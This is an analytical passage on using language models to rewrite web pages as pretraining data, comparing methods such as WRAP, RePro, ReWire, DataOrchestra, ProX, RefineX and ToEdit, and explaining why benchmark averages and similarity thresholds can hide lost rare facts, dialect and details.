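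## Benchmark scores of models trained on rewritten web pages

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and researchers usually average a model's scores across about a dozen benchmarks. Much of the case for rewriting relies on these averages. Several studies find that rewriting web text keeps the average steady or raises it. In Wang and colleagues' last experiment, a similar average rose by ten points while recall of specific facts barely changed. The apparent size of the gain depends on which original text the researchers compare the rewrites with, and on how much original text they leave in the training data.

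### Early results from WRAP and Nemotron-CC

In 2024, Maini and colleagues made an influential case for rewriting with their method WRAP. They had Mistral-7B, a small instruction-tuned model, rewrite pages from C4, then trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on equal parts original and rewritten text. They reported that this took about a third of the usual computation and raised accuracy across 13 tests by more than 2 percent.

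Eight of those tests covered general understanding. A model trained on half of C4 averaged 47.4 percent on them, and a model trained only on rewrites averaged 49.4. About three fifths of that gain came from TruthfulQA, a test about popular misconceptions, where the score rose from 34.1 to 44.0. Maini and colleagues suggest that the rewriter corrects misconceptions as it rephrases. Such corrections would raise the test score but also change what pages claim. A collection of folklore, for example, is legitimate content even though the beliefs it records are false.

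The score on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending for a description of an everyday scene, fell from 46.5 to 45.2. Models trained only on rewrites also became worse at predicting several kinds of human text, including philosophy papers and old books. Maini and colleagues blame the loss of tags and styles that are common in real web pages.

Adding rewrites also made models slightly worse at predicting C4, by less than one point of perplexity. Maini and colleagues considered C4 an unfair test for a model that had also learned from other text, so they tested on a different collection. But C4 was the source of the rewrites, so it is the more relevant test of whether rewriting loses content.

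In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, a model trained on 200 million tokens of web text plus up to 32 rewrites of each document predicted new text from the same source better than a model trained on the originals alone. Adding the rewrites lowered the loss by 0.14 from 3.55. There were so few originals that repeating them had probably stopped helping. Rewrites can therefore improve the prediction of original text, on average, if all the originals are kept in the training data.

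NVIDIA rewrote text on a much larger scale for its *Nemotron-CC* (2024) corpus, in which about two trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens are rewritten. Some of the rewriting instructions limit how much of the original content can be kept. One sets a maximum of eight questions and answers per text, however many facts the text contains. Another lists academic and professional subjects to focus on and includes the direction to "disregard content that does not contain useful facts or knowledge", which might well lead the model to leave out a knitting pattern.

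### A comparison of formats at Hugging Face

Each of these developers reported gains over a baseline they chose themselves. Niklaus and colleagues, most of them at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, compared the methods under the same conditions. In a typical experiment, they used a language model to rewrite about 10.5 billion tokens of web text, mixed the result with an equal amount of original text, and trained a new model with 1.2 billion parameters on the mixture. They then averaged the new model's scores on 12 tests in six categories.

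The default rewriter was the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. The source corpus was FineWeb-HQ, a selection of web pages that a classifier had rated as highly educational. The table gives the results for pages rewritten as step-by-step tutorials. It also includes DCLM, a curated web corpus that had the highest average score of the eight existing datasets tested.

| Test | DCLM, unaltered | Source corpus, unaltered | Tutorials only | Half tutorials, half originals |
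|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.77 | 11.82 | 12.32 | 14.30 |
| HellaSwag | 9.25 | 7.51 | 6.39 | 7.71 |
| PIQA (practical tasks) | 7.42 | 5.73 | 5.66 | 6.07 |
| ARC (school science) | 15.26 | 17.31 | 20.62 | 21.34 |
| TriviaQA (specific facts) | 13.76 | 11.62 | 12.03 | 14.42 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 42.56 | 34.54 | 33.88 | 45.49 |

These scores are useful only for comparing models within this study. They aren't plain percentages of correct answers, since guessing would answer 25 percent of HellaSwag questions correctly.

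The model trained on tutorials alone scored lower on average than the DCLM model, and the model trained on the mixture scored higher. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that original text is still necessary. But the tutorials were rewritten from a different corpus, and the model trained on them alone averaged half a point higher than the model trained on that corpus.

The source corpus also explains much of the loss on HellaSwag. The tutorials scored 2.86 points below DCLM. The unaltered source was already 1.74 points below, and rewriting lowered the score by another 1.12. Training on FineWeb pages with low educational ratings gave a HellaSwag score of 8.95, well above the score for highly rated pages, although the overall average for the low-rated pages was only 8.83. Before any rewriting, the classifier had evidently removed much of the everyday writing that helps on this test.

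Gains on factual tests were uneven. Training on tutorials alone raised the ARC score by 3.31 points over the unaltered source, but raised the TriviaQA score by only 0.41. ARC tests school science, which consists of facts that many web pages state, so a higher score is weak evidence that rewriting preserves facts that only one page contains.

When tutorials were mixed with original text, SQuAD accounted for half of the gain in score, while language understanding, the category that includes HellaSwag and PIQA, accounted for only about 8 percent. These shares assume that each of the six categories counts equally, which closely reproduces the published differences. They don't support Niklaus and colleagues' view that mixing helps mainly by improving language understanding. Mixing also mattered much less for some formats. Models trained on mathematical word problems scored 15.20 without original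 text and 15.31 with it.

The five instructions from *Nemotron-CC* did less well. When Niklaus and colleagues tested them separately, only the question-and-answer instruction beat DCLM, with a score of 14.58. The instruction to disregard text without useful knowledge scored 11.81, within 0.01 points of the unaltered source.

Niklaus and colleagues used their findings to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens in four formats. Tables scored highest, averaging 17.18 when mixed with original text, but they can leave out much of a page. One published sample rewrites a page about Paul Revere Williams, a Black architect in Los Angeles. The version written as a list of frequently asked questions includes his birth year, the number of buildings he designed and the title of his granddaughter's book about him. The table version contains only the names of his famous clients, the fewest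 facts of the four versions. A model trained on all four would see more of the page than one trained only on the tables.

### How much original text to keep

Niklaus and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten text from 10 to 90 percent. They used a different rewriter, SmolLM2, for these experiments and averaged the results over the four formats. The first two columns of the table come from their study. The last column is a calculation of how often a form that the rewriter always removes, such as a dialect construction, would appear in the mixture compared with the source.

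| Share of rewritten text | Average score | Frequency of a form that rewriting removes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.1 | 90% |
| 30% | 15.8 | 70% |
| 50% | 16.4 | 50% |
| 60% | 16.8 | 40% |
| 80% | 16.8 | 20% |
| 90% | 16.7 | 10% |

Every mixture scored higher than DCLM's 13.8. The average was almost the same with 10 percent original text as with 40 percent, although the dialect form would be only a quarter as common at 10 percent. A developer who chose the mixture by average score alone would have no reason to keep the extra original text. The series stops at 90 percent rewritten text, so it doesn't show how far the score falls without any original text.

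For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They measured how well the models predicted human writing from 15 sources, including books, film subtitles and legal texts. Training on rewrites alone was no faster than training on raw web pages. Models trained on a mix of one-third rewrites and two-thirds raw pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained only on raw pages, at large data budgets.

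Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rewritten text was about 30 percent. In their detailed search, they tested 20 percent and 50 percent but nothing in between, so the figure is presumably an estimate. Niklaus and colleagues found the highest scores at 60 to 80 percent. The two studies used different web pages, rewriters and instructions, but they also measured different things, which probably matters too. Lists of questions and answers resemble benchmark questions more than they resemble a novel. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing generally better training data with data that matches the format of the tests.

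Kang and colleagues also report that rewriting slightly narrowed the range of words in the training text. Their models had high loss on words that were common in the test texts but rare or missing in training, including some Danish and Turkish ones. One would expect the same for other rare content. But raw web text had the widest vocabulary and didn't give the lowest loss, so keeping rare words is not enough to produce a good average loss.

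One of their published samples contains an error that loss or a benchmark would be unlikely to reveal. A shop's page advertised a part for a Porsche 911 with "100% more cooling area than the stock unit". The rewriter turned this into a question about the stock unit's cooling area and answered that it was 100 percent more than the stock unit, which applies the figure to the wrong part.

Kang and colleagues saw no sign of model collapse after a single round of training on rewritten text. This is good evidence against the strongest predictions of collapse, under which any machine-written text does damage. It is weaker evidence about rare content, because their measure averages over ordinary human writing and they didn't test specialised tasks.

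### Template collapse

Niklaus and colleagues compared two rewriters of the same size, SmolLM2 and Qwen 3, and found that the one that followed instructions less reliably produced better training data. They asked each to turn web pages into mathematical word problems and examined 10,000 outputs from each.

| | Qwen 3 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with the most common opening | 7,619 | 3,235 |
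| Different openings | 40 | 1,897 |
| Outputs without a single digit | 0.1% | 23.0% |
| Correct equations | 78.9% | 57.3% |
| Average score of trained models, over four formats | 14.49 | 16.55 |

Qwen 3 did the task more accurately, but models learned more from SmolLM2's output. Qwen 3's outputs resembled one another, which Niklaus and colleagues call "template collapse". They argue that a model soon learns a repeated pattern and gains little from seeing it again.

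The count of openings overstates the problem. It is based on only the first ten characters of each output, and the opening that Qwen 3 repeated was the label "Problem:". Repeating that label removes no facts from the corpus. In a smaller sample of 1,000 outputs, where the researchers seem to have compared longer openings, only 115 of Qwen 3's outputs began with identical text.

Results for the other rewriters fit the explanation less well. Falcon 3 produced only 476 different openings but had the second-best average score, 15.54. Gemma 3 produced 1,857, almost as many as SmolLM2, but came second to last with 14.72. Across their experiments, Niklaus and colleagues found only a weak negative correlation (−0.29) between rigid formatting and scores. They suggest that SmolLM2 may also have done well because its developers had specifically trained it to rewrite text.

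Template collapse shows that a rewriter can do exactly what the developer asked and still make very different pages alike in form. It also shows that models can have a high benchmark average even when their training data contains many errors. More than two fifths of SmolLM2's equations were wrong, yet the models trained on its output did best. If wrong equations affect the average so little, a missing name or date is unlikely to affect it more.

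### Choosing what to rewrite

Most rewriting methods treat every page the same way. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DataOrchestra*, let a small model choose a treatment for each passage of up to 1,024 tokens. The model can drop the passage, keep it unchanged or clean it. Cleaning involves one or more of these steps, always in this order:

- deleting whole lines of clutter, such as menus and advertisements
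- repairing broken tables, formulas and grammar without changing the meaning
- adding explanations to text that contains knowledge or reasoning

For the second and third steps, the small model also writes an instruction for that passage, and a rewriter with 4 billion parameters carries it out.

To teach the small model these choices, Huang and colleagues had a much larger model propose a treatment for each example passage. They applied the treatment and had the larger model check the result for lost information and invented facts. If a rewrite failed this check, the rewriter tried again with a corrected instruction, up to five times. The researchers removed any step that kept failing or that changed almost nothing. They then trained the small model on about 300,000 of these examples.

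It dropped or left unchanged about 35 percent of passages. It dropped one that was almost entirely shop prices and product codes, and kept a chatty story about egg salad sandwiches exactly as written because rewriting could have spoiled the author's voice. The option to leave a passage unchanged protects informal writing better than a general instruction to improve every page. But it could still drop unusual documents, such as a list of field names in one parish, which looks similar to a list of product codes.

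Huang and colleagues compared their method with two others, *RePro* and ReWire. They trained models only on each method's output, although *RePro* and ReWire normally mix in original text. They ran ReWire, which plans an improved version of each page, with a rewriter of 4 billion parameters instead of the original 70 billion. The table shows the percentage of questions that models with 7 billion parameters answered correctly.

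| Training text | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web pages | 52.62 | 72.34 | 29.67 | 44.79 |
| Pages filtered by simple rules | 56.23 | 73.34 | 30.35 | 45.41 |
| *RePro* | 47.35 | 70.77 | 30.72 | 43.27 |
| ReWire | 46.28 | 69.33 | 31.63 | 45.00 |
| DataOrchestra | 55.95 | 73.74 | 32.22 | 47.66 |

Training on ReWire data gives a slightly higher average score than training on raw text, but a HellaSwag score more than 6 points lower. Gains on other benchmarks, including about 2 points on MMLU, offset this loss, so the average alone does not show it.

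Filtering by simple rules raised the HellaSwag score, so removing clutter doesn't explain the drop. Huang and colleagues suggest rewritten text lacks the variety and natural flow of human writing. Their own method, which leaves many passages unchanged, kept the score well above the raw text's.

The loss was also much larger in larger models. ReWire's deficit on HellaSwag was 0.67 points at half a billion parameters, 2.38 at 1.5 billion and 6.34 at 7 billion. For *RePro* the deficits were 0.10, 2.00 and 5.27. The largest models were trained on 30 billion tokens instead of 20 billion, so size may not be the only cause. Still, experiments with small models, including most of Hugging Face's, could miss losses that would appear in the models people use. Kang and colleagues similarly found that a high share of rewritten text hurt larger models more.

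HellaSwag's questions are about everyday scenes, not rare knowledge. The drop shows that rewriting can remove a common kind of writing, but it doesn't show what happens to minor facts. Huang and colleagues had a large model compare passages from 700,000 documents before and after rewriting. ReWire lost information and added errors more often than RePro or DataOrchestra. Yet ReWire beat RePro on several knowledge tests, apparently because it expands the text freely. A higher score on a knowledge test therefore doesn't mean that a rewriter was more faithful to its sources.

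### Why an average barely changes when rare knowledge is lost

If a share w of the questions in a test concern rare matters and accuracy on them falls by d points, the overall score falls by

w × d.

If 1 percent of a benchmark's questions are about rare topics and accuracy on them falls from 50 to 25 percent, the overall score falls by 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 percentage points, even though the model answers half as many of those questions correctly.

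A drop of that size is hard to tell from chance. Niklaus and colleagues trained 72 models to measure how much the average score varies when only the starting weights and the order of the training data change. The standard deviation was between 0.16 and 0.49 points. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a researcher would need to train about a dozen models on each kind of text to detect a drop of 0.25 points with reasonable confidence. The gains of 4.7 to 5.2 points that Niklaus and colleagues got from mixing in tables are far too large to be chance.

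Benchmark scores are even harder to interpret when models are small. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that scores at 150 million parameters vary so much that even clear differences in loss don't reliably produce differences on individual tests.

A single unstable test can also reverse the change in an average. When Maini and colleagues added original text to their Wikipedia-style rewrites, the average of four specialised tests rose from 38.6 to 39.4. The score on a fifth, the medical test PubMedQA, dropped by 13 points, so the average of all five fell from 42.7 to 40.8, which looks like evidence against mixing in original text.

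Gains on common questions can hide a loss completely, as in this made-up example.

| Questions | Share of the test | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common matters | 99% | 60.0% | 60.5% |
| Rare matters | 1% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| All | 100% | 59.9% | 60.1% |

The average score rises, and more training runs would only confirm the increase, but the average can hide a loss on rare questions. Reporting those questions separately would reveal the loss without extra work. If 100 questions in a test of 10,000 were about rare matters, and the number of those answered correctly fell from 50 to 25, the drop would be nearly four times the margin expected from the choice of questions alone.

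*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rarely stated facts, also concludes that current evaluation methods obscure how models handle such facts. The 1 percent in the example may be too high, because a test of school science or everyday scenes may contain no question that depends on a fact from a single web page. In that case w is zero, and losing every such fact leaves the score unchanged.

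### What mixing can and can't restore

Hardly any developers train on rewritten text alone, and the original text in the mixture can still supply rare forms that rewriting removes. Models trained on each of Hugging Face's four rewritten formats scored better when original text was mixed in, as did models trained on most of the mixtures that Kang and colleagues tried. Mixing is the best protection available for ordinary web pages, which developers are free to use in both original and rewritten form.

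But the protection depends on which originals go into the mixture. Huang and colleagues tested this with models of half a billion parameters, combining 10 billion tokens of each method's output with 10 billion tokens of original text. They chose the originals either at random or by taking those a quality classifier scored highest, in which case they selected the rewrites the same way. Training on raw web text alone gave an average benchmark score of 37.63.

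| Method | No originals added | Random originals | Highest-scoring text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RePro* | 37.81 | 38.14 | 39.26 |
| ReWire | 38.26 | 38.09 | 39.29 |
| DataOrchestra | 39.99 | 38.90 | 40.13 |

Random original pages made little difference to the average scores of RePro and ReWire and lowered DataOrchestra's. Selecting the highest-scoring text raised all three. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the selection, but the comparison can't confirm this because it includes no model trained only on selected originals.

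ReWire's HellaSwag score was 34.32 without originals, 35.47 with random originals and 34.46 with text selected by a classifier. The selected text gave a better average score than the random originals but did less to restore everyday language. The classifier probably rejects odd documents and dialect too. In the original ReWire experiments, most of the rewritten documents came from pages whose originals weren't in the mixture, so mixing didn't recover what those pages lost. To protect rare content, a developer has to mix in the originals of the rewritten pages, or at least a random sample of them.

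Developers can't mix the original documents with the rewritten ones when the purpose of rewriting is to keep the originals out of training. This applies to documents that contain personal data the developer has no right to use, a company's secrets, examples planted by an attacker, or abuse that the model must not learn to repeat. The studies of mixing all used public web pages, so none of them faced this restriction.

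A developer in that position can still mix in other text that is safe to use. This would probably restore the HellaSwag score, because a model can learn how everyday scenes unfold from almost any human writing. But if the rewriter drops a fact that appeared only in the sensitive document, such as the yield of an old apple variety in a gardener's private email, even a billion tokens of other text won't restore it. The benchmark average would still recover, so in this case it would be an especially misleading sign that nothing was lost.

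DataOrchestra suggests a partial solution, although Huang and colleagues designed it to improve quality, not to protect privacy. A developer could split each sensitive document into short passages, rewrite only those that contain something to remove and keep the rest word for word. In a mail thread with one phone number and forty lines of explanation, most of the explanation would stay unchanged. The program may miss an identifier in a passage it leaves alone, so the safety of this approach depends on how well it detects private details.

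## Rewriters trained or restricted to keep the original content

Most developers who rewrite text prompt an ordinary instruction-tuned model and accept its output. These models haven't been trained to preserve rare content, so some of the losses may come from careless rewriting rather than from rewriting itself.

A careful prompt is not enough to stop a rewriter from adding words. When Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RefineX*, told a large model to clean web pages only by deleting text, its output still contained 5.5 to 19.3 new words per 1,000 tokens, depending on the quality of the original page. Researchers have therefore tried two stricter approaches, training the rewriter to stay close to its source and limiting the edits it can make.

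### Four rewards for a faithful rewrite

For *RePro*, Zichun Yu and Chenyan Xiong of Carnegie Mellon University trained rewriters with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that a program scores highly. Each rewriter produced eight versions of each web page, and the program scored each version in four ways.

| Reward | What earns it | Points |
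|---|---|---|
| Quality | A higher DataMan score than the source | 3 for each point of improvement |
| Meaning | A BERTScore of at least 0.65 | 1 |
| Structure | The same layout as the source, according to a judging model | 1 |
| Length | At most 1.25 times the length of the source | 1 |

DataMan is a language model that rates text from 1 to 5 on criteria such as coherence and professionalism. BERTScore converts the words of two texts into vectors, matches each word with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. Yu and Xiong set the BERTScore threshold at 0.65 because about two thirds of the rewrites they got by prompting alone already reached it.

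An unchanged copy of a page earns 3 points, one for each faithfulness reward. A rewrite that raises quality by one point but fails all three faithfulness conditions also earns 3, and one that raises quality and meets all three conditions earns 6. The rewriter therefore learns to improve pages while staying faithful to them.

Within those limits, however, the rewards don't encourage the rewriter to keep more of the original. A BERTScore of 0.66 earns the same reward as one of 0.99. The length reward sets only a maximum, so it doesn't penalize cutting a page in half. Training also compares the eight versions of a page with one another, and if all eight meet the three conditions, only the quality score separates them. A version that reads better without an awkward date will then rank above one that keeps it.

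The quality reward could also penalize dialect. A judge that scores professionalism may well rate "she is working" above "she be working", and the edit is too small to affect the other rewards.

### What the rewards preserved

Yu and Xiong checked whether rewrites of about 30,000 pages supported, omitted or contradicted the key points of the originals. RePro's rewrites supported about 95 percent of the key points and omitted up to 92 percent fewer than rewrites from WRAP and ReWire, which rely on prompts. RePro's average BERTScore was 0.75, compared with 0.69 when the same 4-billion-parameter model was given a prompt but not trained. The score fell to 0.56 when the training left out the reward for meaning.

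Training with all four rewards also produced the mixture of formats and lengths closest to that of the source corpus. Prompting alone tended to turn pages with headings and lists into plain text, and to shorten pages until they read like summaries. Training without the structure reward produced too many formatted pages, and training without the length reward produced much longer pages. These results are good evidence that prompting causes some losses that training can prevent.

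Yu and Xiong tested whether faithfulness affects what a model learns by training 400-million-parameter models on equal parts original and rewritten text. The table gives the models' average score on 22 tests, where 0 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect, and their score on the five tests of world knowledge.

| Source of the rewrites | Average | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None, original text only | 0.190 | 0.201 |
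| Prompt alone | 0.198 | 0.202 |
| Prompt that also describes the rewards | 0.199 | 0.200 |
| Training with the quality reward only | 0.195 | 0.204 |
| Training with all four rewards | 0.217 | 0.212 |

Removing RePro's faithfulness rewards lowered its average benchmark score from 0.217 to 0.195, so rewriting faithfully doesn't have to reduce benchmark scores. But the knowledge score fell by only 0.008, while the largest drop, from 0.285 to 0.224, was on common-sense tests. The best knowledge score in these experiments, 0.230, came from question-and-answer pairs generated without a faithfulness reward. RePro's higher average is therefore weak evidence that it preserved minor facts.

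A small rewriter can be faithful in this sense. RePro's 1-billion-parameter version produced training text about as good as its 4-billion-parameter version, and RePro was up to 87 times faster than ReWire.

*RePro* also reports that models trained only on its best rewrites did better than models trained only on the best originals. Huang and colleagues got a less favourable result when they retested RePro for DataOrchestra, perhaps because Yu and Xiong had kept only the rewrites that a quality classifier scored highest. Of those rewrites, 63.5 percent came from pages whose originals had scored too low to enter the training mixture, so, as with ReWire, mixing in originals couldn't restore what rewriting had removed from those pages.

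### Losses in RePro's own examples

RePro's published examples show changes that the rewards didn't prevent. In one, a job candidate explains a programming question with "i THINK since FF is 1111 1111", which RePro changed to "Consider the binary representation of 0xFF". The answer stayed correct, but the hesitation and casual voice disappeared. A quality classifier ranked the original page in the bottom 5 percent of the corpus and the rewrite in the top 3 percent.

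RePro removed menu entries such as "Save to my reading list" from a page about a philosophy article, but it also removed the article's DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication. The DOI is the most precise fact on the page, though it looks like clutter. RePro also turned a one-paragraph recipe into a numbered list, but kept all the quantities and the cooking time.

RePro's version of the Gallipoli page keeps all five national death counts, including the 1,370 Indians, but calls the deaths "casualties", a word that normally includes the wounded. It also adds that the Allies withdrew "Despite initial advances", which the original didn't mention, and turns the bulleted list into separate sentences. Yu and Xiong nevertheless describe this rewrite as strictly following the original's content and structure. The same model kept the bullets when it was only prompted to rewrite the page,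 without RePro's training.

### Models that can only delete or tidy

Another way to protect a document is to restrict the rewriter to a few kinds of edits. *Programming Every Example* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes ProX, a method in which a small model writes a short program of edits that a computer then runs on the original text. The model first decides whether to keep or drop the whole document. It then goes through the document in pieces and can delete numbered lines or replace one string with another. Any text the program doesn't mention stays unchanged.

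Bi and colleagues restricted their method, RefineX, even further. They used a 72-billion-parameter model to clean about 5 million pages, then calculated the smallest set of insertions, replacements and deletions that would turn each original into its cleaned version. They discarded the insertions and replacements because these could introduce the model's own preferences. After more filtering, they used about 2 million examples of the remaining deletions to train a 0.6-billion-parameter model. That model can delete lines, delete a string that appears only once on its line, or leave the text unchanged.

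RefineX added no new words, by design, and ProX added at most 0.32 per 1,000 tokens. Neither method can rephrase a dialect sentence into standard English. Both could remove a phone number from an email thread and leave the rest unchanged, though neither paper tests its method on private data.

However, such methods repair very little. RefineX leaves spelling mistakes in place on the grounds that they hardly matter in a large corpus. It also can't reconstruct a broken table or explain an unclear step. Rewriting helps a model learn rare facts by presenting each one in several wordings, which neither method can do.

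Models trained on the edited text still scored higher on benchmarks. Bi and colleagues trained 750-million-parameter models on 20 billion tokens of each kind of text. The average over ten tests was 41.6 percent for raw pages, 42.4 for ProX's line edits and 42.9 for RefineX. On HellaSwag, where free rewriting had lowered scores, RefineX raised them from 38.0 to 39.4. In Yu and Xiong's own comparison, though, RePro had a higher average than ProX at every model size.

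### What deletion can remove

Restricting the words a method can add doesn't stop it from deleting original content. ProX can drop whole documents, and in one published example it drops a radio programme's page about the writer Michael Lewis. The page summarises the story of a refugee from Bosnia who got into a better school thanks to an essay he had copied from a stolen library book. Zhou and colleagues present this as removing a document with little information. The page is short and badly laid out, but the story is legitimate content, and a rewriter would probably have kept at least part of it.

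ProX also dropped a discussion in which students worked out how chemical bonds form. That deletion is easier to defend because the goal was to build a mathematics corpus. On a university staff page, it deleted the first six lines, which contained a lecturer's job title as well as the telephone number and address.

Zhou and colleagues report that fewer than 0.5 percent of ProX's programs failed. This figure counts programs that repeated themselves, did nothing or tried to remove text that wasn't there. It doesn't count bad decisions, so the program that deleted the refugee's story is counted as a success. In one of the failures, the model tried to erase a DOI from a list of references but gave a code that didn't appear in the text, which left the document intact.

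Bi and colleagues used DataMan to find out how often each method made a page worse.

| Method | Pages rated 2 | Pages rated 3 | Pages rated 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free rewriting by the large model | 0.38% | 3.39% | 3.59% |
| The deletions from those rewrites, without the other edits | 1.05% | 7.95% | 8.80% |
| ProX | 0.96% | 5.47% | 5.64% |
| RefineX | 0.66% | 4.58% | 4.86% |

The second row shows that a deletion harmless in a full rewrite can lose information if a program discards the insertions. The rewriter may have deleted a clumsy clause because it put the same information elsewhere. RefineX did better than the examples it learned from, probably because Bi and colleagues filtered out the riskiest ones. But DataMan rates text quality, not faithfulness, so a page could lose an odd detail and still get a higher rating.

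Deletion can also change the meaning of a page. If a page introduces a list with "The following claims are false" and the program treats that line as a heading and removes it, the page now presents those claims as true, even though every remaining sentence is original.

### Replacing only predictable words

*How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes ToEdit, a method that restricts which tokens of a human text can be replaced. A language model calculates how probable each token is, given the text around it. ToEdit replaces only the high-probability tokens, drawing the replacements from the model's own predictions. It therefore keeps the unlikely words, which is the reverse of the usual bias in rewriting.

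ToEdit should therefore preserve rare content. The name of the 1931 prize winner is hard to predict, so it stays, and so does the "be" in "she be working" if the model gives most of the probability to "is". ToEdit also changes little of the text. If a token has a probability of 0.99 and the method samples from the model's full distribution, it will draw the same token about 99 times in 100.

ToEdit can't clean a corpus because it leaves improbable text in place, including misspellings, spam and the digits of a phone number. It only adds some variation to ordinary wording.

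Zhu and colleagues found that models did worse as the share of fully synthetic text in their training data rose, and that this text covered only a small part of the range of human writing. They also proved that, with their kind of editing, the average error of a simple statistical model stays below a fixed limit over repeated rounds. A limit on average error in such a model doesn't guarantee that any particular fact survives.

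The four methods compare as follows.

| Method | What the model can change | What it can repair | What is most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePro | Anything, subject to rewards | Grammar, clarity, layout, clutter | Minor details, tone and list formats |
| ProX | Documents, lines and chosen strings | Clutter and broken strings | Unusual documents, and lines that look like clutter |
| RefineX | Lines and strings, by deletion only | Clutter | Lines that look like clutter, and words that qualify a claim |
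| ToEdit | Words that the model finds predictable | Very little | Very little, but errors and private data stay too |

### Why a similarity threshold misses a date

Much of the case for faithful rewriting depends on automatic checks, most often similarity scores. A date such as "on 14 March 1931" is four words, or 1.3 percent of a 300-word page.

BERTScore usually combines two averages. P is how well the words of the rewrite match the source, and R is how well the words of the source match the rewrite:

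F = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose P and R are both 0.75, so F is also 0.75, the average for RePro. If the rewriter drops the date and its four words no longer match anything, R falls to 0.74 and F to 0.745. F is still well above the threshold of 0.65, and because the reward has only two values, the rewrite gets the same reward as before.

Under the same assumptions, F falls to 0.65 only when R falls to about 0.57. The rewriter could drop nearly a quarter of the source's words before it lost the reward. In practice it could drop more, because a dropped word usually resembles some word in the rewrite.

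Raising the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because a rewrite that rewords every sentence but keeps every fact can score lower than a near copy with one wrong year. A threshold strict enough to catch the missing date would therefore reject most substantial rewrites.

### What key points and checking models overlook

Key-point recall is a better measure because it is based on particular statements, but those statements are only the main points of a page. For an article about a literary prize, they might include the prize's founder, its purpose and the year it began, but probably not an individual entry in the table of winners.

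A high score on the selected facts is little evidence about the others, as with the 4chan quiz. No published study seems to have measured RePro fact by fact, the way Wang and colleagues measured other methods on Wikipedia. Huang and colleagues' comparison with ReWire supports the ranking of the two methods but not the 95 percent figure.

Another weakness is that the checker may resemble the rewriter. Yu and Xiong's larger rewriter started as Qwen3-4B, and their structure judge was the same model with a different prompt. The judge's prompt included turning a bulleted list into sentences as an example of a failure, but the trained rewriter still made that change to the Gallipoli page.

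Even a checker from another company may overlook the facts that the rewriter drops, since different models largely keep the same claims when they summarize a text. If a rewriter drops a quarter of the facts and a checker overlooks a tenth of all omissions, 2.5 percent of the facts disappear unnoticed, provided the errors are independent. But if the checker overlooks 60 percent of the facts that the rewriter tends to drop, 15 percent disappear unnoticed.

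*Kimi K2*, Moonshot AI's report on its large model, describes a check of this general kind. As an initial quality control step before training, the developers compared the "semantic alignment" of each rewritten passage with its source. The report doesn't identify the checker, the threshold or the share of passages that failed. It lists factual accuracy and invented content among the remaining problems in extending rewriting to new kinds of sources. The check probably catches a passage that has drifted off its subject, but whether it would catch a missing year depends on details that Moonshot AI hasn't published.

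### Checks that would catch a rare item

The simplest useful check compares names, numbers and dates before and after rewriting. Let E(x) be the set of such items in a source document and E(y) the set in its rewrite. The share that survived is

|E(x) ∩ E(y)| / |E(x)|,

and the program should also list each missing item. One lost date among fifty items barely changes the share, but it still appears on the list. A list of items that occur only in the rewrite would expose inventions, such as a stand-in name for a prize winner or an archduke who wasn't in the original.

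Simple rules can find most numbers and dates without a language model, so this part of the check doesn't depend on a model's judgment of which details matter. The rules must allow for harmless changes. In the programming example, "Nov 10, 2011" became "November 10, 2011", which a program that compared exact characters would report as a loss. Finding names usually takes a trained model, which may miss unusual ones.

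The main drawback of this check is false alarms. For example, the crawler metadata on the raw Gallipoli page is full of version numbers and dates that a good rewrite should drop. A developer could first remove such clutter with a deletion program, then rewrite the page and compare the result with the cleaned version. A person can also search everything the program deleted for names and dates. If the rewrite is meant to protect privacy, the check also needs a list of the identifiers that the rewriter was supposed to replace.

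Developers can't review every item that rewriting removes from billions of pages, but they can count how many documents in the source corpus contain each one. Little is lost if a name disappears from one page but appears on 10,000 others. When no other page contains the name, the program can have the page rewritten again or keep the original passage. This would concentrate the extra work on rare content.

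Comparing items doesn't show whether they still mean the same thing. The Gallipoli rewrite would pass because it still has 1,370 next to "Indian", even though it changed deaths to casualties. Kang and colleagues' rewriter described a Porsche cooling part wrongly, but that rewrite would also pass because it kept the figure of 100 percent. A second check could show a model the original and rewritten sentences that contain the number and ask only whether the number still describes the same thing. The model should be less likely to miss a changed detail when comparing two sentences than when judging a whole page.

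Changes in form have to be measured separately. A program can compare the number of list items and table rows before and after rewriting, which would flag the Gallipoli page. For dialect, a parser or a short list of patterns could count constructions such as the habitual "be" across the whole corpus, as long as people who speak the dialect check a sample. If a corpus contained 10,000 such sentences before rewriting and 1,000 afterwards, the loss would be obvious, even if every page had passed its similarity test.

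When a program deletes a whole document, there is no rewrite to compare with the original. A developer can instead record the source, language and type of each deleted page, compare deletion rates across these groups, and have people read a random sample from each. A reader would probably have noticed the refugee's story, which was not apparent from the failure rate of less than 0.5 percent.
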